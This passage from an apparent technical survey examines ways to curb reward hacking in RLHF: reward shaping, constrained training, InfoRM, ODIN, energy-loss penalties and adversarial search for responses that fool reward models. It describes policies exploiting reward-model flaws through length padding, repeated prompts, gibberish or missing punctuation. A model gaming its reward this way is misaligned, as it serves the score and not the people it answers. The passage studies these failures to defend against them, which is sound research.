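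The benefit was largest when the reward model had the least training data. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the sign test, so the test doesn't replace the KL penalty. The test added almost no training time, while AdvPO made each step about 45% slower for Pythia 1B. Unlike AdvPO, the test doesn't need the reward model's training data, but without that data it treats errors in every direction of the weights as equally plausible.

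Responses with a larger Δ were more likely to keep their sign when the researchers added noise to the whole reward model (rank correlation 0.72). Their signs also matched the gold model's more often, which is better evidence because a stable sign can still be wrong.

### Scarce data and shared error

These methods can detect that a response is unlike the training data, or that its score depends on poorly determined weights. Like ensembles, they cannot detect an error that the data consistently support. Sun and colleagues showed this by reversing a growing share of PURM's training labels. Its uncertainty rose until half of the labels were wrong, then fell as the labels more consistently supported the reversed preference.

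The last-layer formula has the same limitation. Suppose labelers prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. In a direction that only length affects, collecting a hundred times as many responses makes the uncertainty ten times smaller but doesn't reduce the error. If 10,000 training responses have a length feature of size 1, the penalty for each further unit of length is 0.01b. Zhang and colleagues tried values of b up to about 3.9, which gives a penalty of at most 0.04. If the reward model adds 1 point per unit of length, the policy still gains at least 0.96 points for each unit, so optimization still favors longer answers.

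## Reshaping, bounding and combining reward scores

Penalties for uncertainty lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. A less compute-intensive approach applies one fixed formula to every score before optimization, usually to reduce the influence of very high scores. It doesn't require estimating uncertainty or changing the reward model.

### Why the scale of a score matters

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one response to the other, not how much better it is. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two responses that people would prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. They score 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference. The 2.3-point gap between them equals the gap between a response preferred to the reference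 50% of the time and one preferred to it 91% of the time.

Suppose one response scores about 2.3 points higher than another. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the higher-scoring response rather than the other by 10. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 10 billion. But if the reference response is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. The reward model probably can't measure this difference either, because it would affect only about one choice in a hundred.

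### What each formula does to the gradient

Policy-gradient training depends on the gaps between rewards, and replacing each score r with f(r) changes those gaps. For two responses with similar scores, the gap is multiplied by about f′(r), the slope of f. Where the slope is close to zero, moving to higher-scoring responses barely increases the reward, while the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference policy.

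The table gives the slopes of four formulas, where z is the score minus that of a reference response.

| Reward | Slope at z = −4 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered score, z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling, min(z, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, σ(z) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(z) | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.018 |

Centering subtracts the same reference score from all scores for a prompt. This can make the gradient less noisy, but it doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels in Z(x). Centering can affect the optimal policy if a nonlinear function is then applied to the scores. For example, the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, so without centering, a ceiling of 5 might limit the scores of mediocre responses to one prompt and never apply to another.

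Normalization subtracts a running mean from the reward and divides by a running standard deviation s. The division has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by s. It scales all differences between scores by the same factor, so it does not selectively reduce the incentive to pursue very high scores. Min–max scaling, (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), is also linear, but its slope falls whenever the policy reaches a new highest score, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

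Clipping removes the incentive to push scores beyond a limit only if the limit is fixed. A limit set one standard deviation above the running mean rises along with the policy's scores. A sigmoid levels off gradually at both high and low scores, so the policy also learns little from comparing two very bad responses, whereas the log-sigmoid levels off only at high scores.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

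Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and write G for that event. The target policy reweights the reference policy's responses by how likely they are to be good:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y)^(1/β).

By Bayes' rule, β = 1 gives the reference policy's distribution conditional on the response being good. A smaller β favours responses that are more certain to be good. For any reward u, the KL-penalized objective has an optimal policy proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β), so the two policies match if u = log P(G | x, y). The Bradley–Terry model gives that probability as σ(r − r_ref), and therefore

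u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ).

In the earlier example, the rewards become log 0.99 and log 0.999, which are only 0.009 apart. The probability of the better response relative to the other then rises by a factor of 1.01 at β = 1 and 1.09 at β = 0.1.

The formula also limits how much errors in the reward model can change the policy. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for each prompt, estimated from 64 responses. About 15% of that policy's responses then have at least an even chance of being good. At β = 1, the optimal policy can therefore make a response at most 1/(0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 13 times as likely as it was under the starting policy, even if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 6,800 times.

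They tested the formula on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO against reward models with 220 million parameters. For harmlessness, the reference responses were refusals such as "I can't answer that". Across a range of β values, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every KL divergence. This held under both evaluators used, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a prompted PaLM 2 model.

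At the same divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores. They also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Centering alone did not improve on the raw score, and a log-sigmoid without centering did worse.

### Comparing different shapes

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two design rules. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows both rules by averaging a sigmoid over M responses y₁, …, y_M from the reference policy:

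u(x, y) = (1/M) Σ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_m) ).

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to that reference response. Training starts from the reference policy, where the differences are near zero and the sigmoid is steepest.

One argument for bounding rewards is that very large ones make it hard to train PPO's critic, the network that learns to predict future rewards by minimizing squared errors. Poor predictions then destabilize the policy's updates. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards keep the variance of the critic's targets below 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. At their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, so the theorem guarantees very little. The argument gets better support from the simpler fact that a single final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

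In their main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples, using a KL coefficient of 0.005. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass over the data. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the fine-tuned starting model, whose responses had an average length of 899.

| Reward | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
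| Normalized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation from running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Weight-averaged reward model (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

These figures are from the end of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main advantage is that the policy stays near its best for longer, which makes it easier to choose the right checkpoint. During a second pass over the data, the win rates for WARM and min–max scaling declined, while PAR's stayed high. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

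The KL coefficient, 0.005, was also very small for the raw score. At that value, the step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's relative probability by about 6 under PAR and by more than 10^200 under the raw score. In other runs with the raw score, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, as did a fixed ceiling. A better-tuned KL penalty might therefore have closed much of the gap.

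The log-sigmoid's poor result seems to conflict with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who compared rewards across many KL coefficients. The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid have almost the same slope well above the reference. The log-sigmoid may have done worse because its reference is at the 85th percentile, which makes the reward level off later, or because its slope is steeper for bad responses. Fu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

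Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference for the policy's responses tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 80%, but less closely above that. At 80%, a sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, so PAR keeps rewarding higher scores in the range where the reward model is less reliable. They leave open how quickly the reward should level off.

In a second set of experiments, four base models were trained on helpful dialogue. PPO training of Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed with the raw score but remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward.

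PAR helped less under GRPO. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR, while DPO reached about 74%. Qwen finished slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a critic. GRPO's normalization could also contribute, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When every response in a group scores highly, this enlarges the small differences that the sigmoid leaves.

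### Penalties based on hidden states

Developers can also try to make the reward model itself produce less extreme scores. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that the length of the last layer's weight vector stays near 1 during training, so the Bradley–Terry loss widens the gaps between scores by changing the hidden states (the feature vectors that the last layer turns into scores). The lengths of the hidden states become increasingly uneven, which Hong, Lee and colleagues argue is the main reason reward models fail on new prompts and new kinds of response.

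Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds a penalty to the reward model's loss:

λ · (average score in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues say the BSR penalty acts most strongly on extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's own score. But that is the gradient of the average squared score, whereas the published formula squares the average. Its gradient is the same for every response in the batch, and a batch with scores of 10 and −10 has no penalty. Hidden-state lengths did vary less with BSR, but the formula doesn't account for this.

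On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, BSR made an 8-billion-parameter model more accurate on hard comparisons, where the responses differ subtly, but less accurate on easy ones.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because earlier work found that accuracy on the hard comparisons best predicts how good the resulting policy will be. In their own test, the gain was small. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the model with λ = 0.001 had a length-corrected win rate of 9.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 8.4% for one trained against the ordinary reward model. They report this difference of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% increase. Average response length changed much more, falling from 2,180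 to 1,337.

In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, the gold score stalled in the second half of training without BSR but kept rising with it. *BaseReward* (2025), which studied reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty at weights up to 0.1 but left it out of the default configuration.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, use the policy's hidden states instead of the reward model's. They define the energy loss of the policy's final layer as

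ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, and h_in and h_out are the vectors entering and leaving the layer. They average this over the tokens of a response. Energy loss rose during PPO training, and it was highest in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, subtracts the change since fine-tuning from the score:

u = r − η · |ΔE_policy − ΔE_SFT|,

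where ΔE_SFT is the fine-tuned model's energy loss on the same prompt and η sets the strength. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses to those of other methods, and how often it preferred the other method's. All the policies started from Llama3-8B.

| Opponent | Helpful dialogue: won–lost | AlpacaFarm: won–lost | TL;DR: won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 76%–7% | 68%–12% | 66%–13% |
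| PPO with a KL penalty | 59%–11% | 51%–20% | 57%–18% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69%–9% | 58%–16% | 46%–22% |
| Ensemble, mean | 64%–9% | 57%–16% | 52%–20% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 48%–15% | 45%–23% | 56%–18% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59%–10% | 49%–21% | 40%–24% |
| WARM | 56%–11% | 53%–19% | 43%–23% |
| InfoRM | 40%–21% | 39%–25% | 38%–25% |

EPPO generally had its smallest lead over InfoRM, a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences. Combining EPPO with InfoRM did better than InfoRM alone. EPPO also did well with three other base models, although with Mistral-7B on harmlessness it beat the KL penalty by only 36% to 34%.

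The theory behind EPPO is less convincing. Miao and colleagues prove that the mutual information between prompts and responses, a measure of how much a response depends on its prompt, is at most

E[ (ΔE + α)² ] / (2s²) + a constant,

where s is a positive constant and α is the average of ‖h_out‖₁ − ‖h_in‖₁. They conclude that rising energy loss makes responses less relevant, at least below a threshold. But −α is the average energy loss, so the expectation is simply the variance of energy loss across prompts. Raising the energy loss equally for every prompt leaves the bound unchanged. The case for EPPO therefore rests on its experiments. Stronger optimization might also find policies that keep their energy loss steady while exploiting the reward model in other ways.

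### Adding rewards as a soft logical AND

Developers often train separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and add up the scores. A very high score for one quality can then make up for failure on the other. The log-sigmoid limits this. If z₁ and z₂ are the centered scores, and people's judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given prompt and response, then

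log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) = log( P(good on the first) · P(good on the second) ) = log P(good on both).

Adding the transformed rewards therefore acts as a soft logical AND. The first two responses in this table come from an example by Wang and colleagues, and the third is an added case with a large error in the helpfulness score.

| Response | Helpfulness, z₁ | Harmlessness, z₂ | Sum of scores | Probability of being good on both |
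|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Harmless, not very helpful | −0.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.45 |
| Harmful, overrated on helpfulness | 12.0 | −3.0 | 9.0 | 0.05 |

The raw sum scores the first two responses equally, but the transformed reward favors the first. It multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8 at β = 1 and by about 400 at β = 0.1. The overrated response ranks first under the raw sum but last under the transformed reward, because raising z₁ from 4 to 12 adds less than 0.02 to the transformed reward.

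The independence assumption can fail. For example, if both reward models measure the same quality, the sum counts it twice, which has the same effect as halving β.

In experiments with both rewards, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a win if, for each quality, a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median. The sum of transformed scores won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both with PPO and with best-of-n for n up to 191. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, so the transformed sum's advantage there probably came from the soft AND and not from less overoptimization. With PPO, the advantage grew at high KL divergences, where policies trained on raw scores overoptimized. The win criterion suits the transformed reward because both require success on each quality, so a developer willing to trade one quality for the other might see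 a smaller benefit.

### Holding each reward at its own limit

The log-sigmoid weakens the incentive to increase a reward near a chosen reference level, but the reward may stop being useful at a different level. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead measure the value at which each reward stops being useful, which they call the proxy point, and hold the reward at that value.

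They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the true quality. When they optimized either reward alone, true quality rose and then fell, and the reward's value at the peak was its proxy point.

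The proxy points change when a policy trains on both rewards, because the rewards are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that both rewards encourage the same excess, so that true quality is r₁ + r₂ − (r₁ + r₂)²/4. If one reward stays at zero, quality peaks when the other reaches 2. But if both reach 2, quality falls back to zero, because it is highest when the rewards add up to 2. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to true quality as a function of both rewards, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the separate proxy points.

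They then use these values as thresholds θ_i in a constrained problem:

minimize KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E_π[r_i] = θ_i for every reward i.

To solve it, they give each reward a weight μ_i, called a Lagrange multiplier, and form

L(π, μ) = −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μ_i ( E_π[r_i] − θ_i ).

Training changes the policy to raise L and the weights to lower it. With step size η, the weight update is

μ_i ← μ_i + η( θ_i − E_π[r_i] ).

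With a threshold of 0.5 and η = 0.1, an average reward of 0.3 raises the weight by 0.02, and an average of 0.6 lowers it by 0.01. If the reward stays above its threshold, the weight eventually becomes negative and the policy learns to reduce that reward. In another version, the reward only has to reach its threshold and the weight can't become negative, so the reward can exceed its threshold while the policy optimizes the other reward.

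For fixed weights, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ μ_i r_i). This is the same exponential reweighting as in ordinary KL-penalized training, so the method mainly changes how developers choose the weights.

Both versions achieved higher true quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues chose those weights from 10 trial runs, the same number they used to find the thresholds. The version that holds rewards at their thresholds did slightly better by the end and was more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than the separate proxy points. Raising the thresholds by 10% caused overoptimization, while lowering them by 10% limited the final quality.

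Finding the thresholds requires measuring true quality. To reduce the number of training runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds within a single run. They trained the policy to reach one set of thresholds, measured its true quality, and used the result to choose the next set. This worked well, but they caution that the range of possible thresholds was small, so the initial guesses had a fair chance of including a good one. They also used an automatic measure of true quality, whereas locating thresholds to within 10% using human judges could take many thousands of comparisons.

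Dai and colleagues used the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They found the threshold by training policies without a KL penalty and scoring them with a gold reward model, then repeated this and kept the most conservative value. With only one reward, the method amounts to choosing β so that the average score equals the threshold.

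### When the reward model ranks responses wrongly

A bound can help when higher scores indicate better answers only up to a point, and worse answers beyond it. In the earlier example, where the reward model's scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, the best KL penalty gave 67% correct answers.

Now suppose the developer caps the score and makes the KL penalty negligible. The optimal policy then draws from the reference policy's answers that score at or above the ceiling:

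| Ceiling | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 72% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 6 | 13% |

A reward ceiling of 2 does better than the best KL penalty, but a ceiling of 6 gives little protection against overoptimization. The proxy scores alone can't show which ceiling is right.

Capping the reward score cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one, any function that never decreases as the score rises either keeps that order or makes the two equal. With a single reward, a strictly increasing function also leaves the response selected by best-of-n unchanged.

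A policy can also reach the reward ceiling without improving its answers. If the reward model adds a point for every extra paragraph, useful or not, and the ceiling is 2 points above the reference response's score, the policy can earn the maximum reward by adding two empty paragraphs. After that, improving the answer doesn't increase the reward.

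## Training reward models to withstand optimization

If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, reshaping its scores cannot correct the ranking, so developers have to train the model differently. They can make it larger, collect more comparisons or add a sum-to-zero penalty. They can also restrict what its features encode, change the comparisons it is trained on, or search for responses it scores too highly.

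### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with people on held-out comparisons. This accuracy is an average over responses like those in the training data, so it can hide errors that a policy will exploit. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reward model on 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. Its held-out accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 66% for always choosing the longer response. It agreed with people 86.8% of the time when they preferred the longer response, but only 39.3% when they preferred the shorter one.

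Rare errors barely affect accuracy. Suppose one held-out pair in 1,000 contains a kind of response that the reward model badly overrates. Correcting this error would raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet a policy trained against the model might give that kind of response to half of its prompts. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how far training moves the policy.

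*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a policy optimized against it. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, optimized a policy against each, and used the other reward models in turn as the gold standard. The rank correlation between policy quality and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different policies.

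### InfoRM's information bottleneck

InfoRM, from the same group as EPPO, limits how much information about a response can reach the score. A language model with an extra output layer, the encoder, turns each response into K means m_k and K standard deviations s_k. The reward model then draws a noisy code,

z_k = m_k + s_k · ε_k, with ε_k standard normal,

and a small network g, the decoder, computes the score from z. Training minimizes

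A reward model can be trained with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about a response reaches the reward head. The training loss is −E[ log σ( g(z⁺) − g(z⁻) ) ] + λ · E[ I(y⁺) + I(y⁻) ], with I(y) = ½ Σ_k ( m_k² + s_k² − 1 − log s_k² ). Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, z⁺ and z⁻ are latent vectors sampled from their Gaussian encodings, g is the reward head, σ is the logistic function, and m_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of latent dimension k for response y. The first term trains the model to score the preferred response higher. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes encodings that diverge from a standard normal distribution. This penalty is intended to remove features irrelevant to human preferences, which a policy could otherwise exploit to raise its reward.

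The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the KL divergence of each code from a standard normal distribution, which limits the information the code carries. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response carries no information and adds no penalty. A dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3 nats to I(y), so the encoder will use it only if doing so improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

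An information bottleneck removes details that don't help predict the labels, such as quirks of individual training examples. Like an ensemble, it can still keep a bias that the labels support, such as a preference for longer responses.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* extends InfoRM to detect and penalize reward hacking. GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked if they missed the request or were too cautious, verbose, or repetitive. Across four base models and 15 datasets, these responses were outliers among InfoRM's codes. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features were less reliable signs of hacking.

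The distance of a response from the fine-tuned model's responses is

D(y) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes for the fine-tuned model's responses. This Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to normal variation. If those responses vary by 0.1 in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The formula closely resembles the last-layer uncertainty estimate in AdvPO, but it compares a response with the fine-tuned model's responses rather than with the preference data.

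The extension uses this distance, D(y), in a penalty called IBL, which trains the policy on r(y) − γ · D(y), so the policy can change its wording freely as long as its codes remain typical. It also uses the distance to calculate MOP, an indicator of hacking. MOP is the share of responses whose distance would be exceeded less than 1% of the time if the codes were normally distributed. During ordinary PPO training, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply as outliers appeared.

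The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the first method's responses and how often it preferred the second's, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

| Base model | InfoRM vs ordinary reward model with KL: helpful | Harmless | InfoRM with IBL vs InfoRM with KL: helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64%–10% | 35%–28% | 57%–13% | 30%–24% |
| Mistral-7B | 71%–9% | 38%–33% | 51%–16% | 33%–27% |
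| Qwen2.5-7B | 62%–15% | 30%–38% | 51%–17% | 32%–28% |
| Llama3-8B | 63%–12% | 25%–27% | 62%–17% | 32%–26% |

Without IBL, InfoRM had a large lead on helpfulness, but for two of the four base models it lost on harmlessness to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Its win rate on the harmlessness prompts also fell late in training. With IBL, it beat the ordinary model with a KL penalty in all eight comparisons.

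InfoRM's gains hardly showed in held-out accuracy. With Llama2-7B, the ordinary reward model scored 73.6% on held-out helpfulness comparisons and InfoRM scored 73.7%. Yet when policies were trained against each model without a KL penalty, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy 58.5% of the time and the ordinary model's policy 13.9%. InfoRM was more accurate on RewardBench, whose comparisons come from other sources, scoring 68.7% to the ordinary model's 64.9%.

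GPT-4 identified the hacked responses and also judged the policies, so its errors could affect both results. The low MOP of policies trained with IBL is also weak evidence that they stopped hacking, because IBL penalizes the distance used to calculate MOP.

### A separate head for length

ODIN targets length directly. Its reward model has two final layers, or heads, on the same features, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses the sum of their scores, r_Q + r_L. Chen and colleagues then add

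|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) + |w_Q · w_L|,

where ρ is the correlation within a training batch and w_Q and w_L are the heads' weight vectors. The first two terms push the correlation with length out of the quality head and into the length head, and the third keeps the two weight vectors perpendicular. Setting w_Q to zero would satisfy the first and third terms trivially, so they also normalize both vectors. After training, they discard the length head and optimize the policy on r_Q alone.

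The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and held-out accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, to 69.2%. On pairs where people preferred the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance. One possible reason is that each batch mixes prompts, so a score can have no correlation with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

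Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length so that GPT-4's bias toward long answers would not determine the results. Above 210 tokens, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, under both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. This held even though the ordinary model's runs had a larger tuning budget that included reward clipping and length penalties. Eight student raters also preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested, though they were instructed to value brevity.

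Later groups did not reproduce this advantage. In one replication that Lamparth and colleagues describe, ODIN won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, but the replication compared policies after equal training rather than at equal length. In another, ODIN scored below its starting model, which suggests that the run may have failed.

### Changing the comparisons

RRM (robust reward model training) changes the training data instead of adding a term for each unwanted feature. It pairs a response to the current prompt with a response to another prompt. The second response may be long, confident and well formatted, but it doesn't answer the question, so it should be ranked lower. Training on such pairs teaches the reward model not to let these features make up for irrelevance. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a policy trained with DPO on the resulting reward had a length-corrected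 win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary reward model, and gave shorter answers. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Causal methods are designed so that the score depends only on what makes a response better. One 2025 approach penalizes differences in the distribution of the reward model's features across values of an unwanted attribute, such as between long and short responses. Matching distributions are necessary for the attribute to have no effect on the score, but not sufficient, because two groups can have the same distribution even if changing the attribute would change individual scores. With PPO, one version reduced bias and raised accuracy on film and restaurant reviews. Another lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, although that run may have failed.

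Other causal methods add counterfactual pairs, in which the responses differ in only one attribute. Kim, Oh and Lee used this method against length bias in 2026, and their policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. CROME, also from 2026, has a language model list the attributes that should matter for each question and builds pairs from them. It raised the win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. Neither result includes an uncertainty estimate. Both methods also depend on a person or model correctly deciding which attributes should matter.

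Max–min training avoids that decision by optimizing for the worst case over a set of admissible reward functions. It protects against an error only if at least one function in the set would reveal it, so the choice of set matters as much as the choice of attributes does in causal methods.

### Finding responses that fool the reward model

Adversarial training searches for overrated responses before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with Adv-RM, which uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, with each model's scores scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

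1. They train an attacking policy with reinforcement learning. If R₁ scores a response above the fine-tuned model's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is R₁ − λR₂, and otherwise it gets a much lower reward. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12. At λ = 10, a response that scores 0.5 under R₁ and −3 under R₂ earns 30.5, while one that scores 3 and 2 earns −17. The attacker therefore looks for responses that R₂ considers terrible and R₁ considers slightly better than average.
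2. They keep responses that pass the R₁ threshold and for which R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the fine-tuned model's responses.
3. They pair each attack with an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average, and label the attack as the rejected response. No person checks these labels.
4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded.

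The attacks also worked on large public reward models. The table shows how often human judges agreed that a response the reward model preferred was the worse of the two, based on 50 responses per method.

| Reward model | Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary overoptimization | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

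Skywork's reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. Most of the attacks were bad responses, which supports the automatic labels in step 3.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against the hardened reward models. With human preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, which gave its best results at about 80 steps. In a second setup with a gold reward model, the hardened reward model reduced the late decline in gold reward but raised the peak only slightly. Adversarial training therefore mainly makes the choice of when to stop less critical. The whole pipeline took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

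RRM was a strong baseline in the same experiments, though its training was less stable. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. RewardBench accuracy again did not predict the difference, at 84.0% for the hardened model and 83.3% for the ordinary one.

The experiments also show that large disagreements between reward models reveal bad responses, while small ones are mostly noise. R₁ − λR₂ had almost no correlation with the gold score among the fine-tuned model's responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacks. As with other ensembles, errors that the two models share go undetected, so they remain after retraining.

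*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that needs no second reward model. REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. For each pair, a policy trained on the same preferences rewrites the good response. At every step it chooses from the most likely tokens, picking one that gives the text so far a low reward without being too improbable. (The published formula has the wrong sign on the probability term and would favour improbable tokens.) A policy trained on reversed preferences rewrites the bad response in the same way, but picks tokens that give a high reward.

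REFORM then keeps the new good responses that score below the original bad one and the new bad responses that score above the original good one. It labels each response according to the policy that wrote it and retrains the reward model on the enlarged dataset. The additions increase the data by about 10%, whereas RRM multiplied it by eight.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM by padding responses with unnecessary text or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy fell. In the version they published in 2026, REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average, though it did slightly worse than ordinary training when words were capitalized. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but both drops are within the sampling error for 512 test pairs. Policies trained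 with REFORM were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so we can't tell from them whether the hardened reward model would have allowed longer training.

### Reward bias substitution

Most of these remedies remove particular errors in the reward model, and a policy optimized just as hard may exploit others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where correcting one bias makes the policy exploit another feature that correlates with it.

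For example, suppose length and expressed confidence are normally distributed among the reference policy's responses, each with standard deviation 1, and have correlation c. The reward model adds 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence, though neither improves the response. At β = 1, KL-penalized training raises average confidence by 0.5 + c. If longer responses tend to hedge more, with c = −0.5, the effects of the two rewards cancel and average confidence doesn't change. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.5, because training no longer favours longer responses, which hedge more. If c = 0, removing the reward for length doesn't affect confidence.

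Both cases have the same reward model and correction. They differ only in the reference policy, and a benchmark of fixed responses contains no information about it. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four reference policies for which the same correction has different outcomes: it improves quality cleanly, improves quality while shifting another bias, shifts the bias without improving quality, or lowers quality without shifting any bias. Every score computed on the fixed benchmark is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes each response's true reward.

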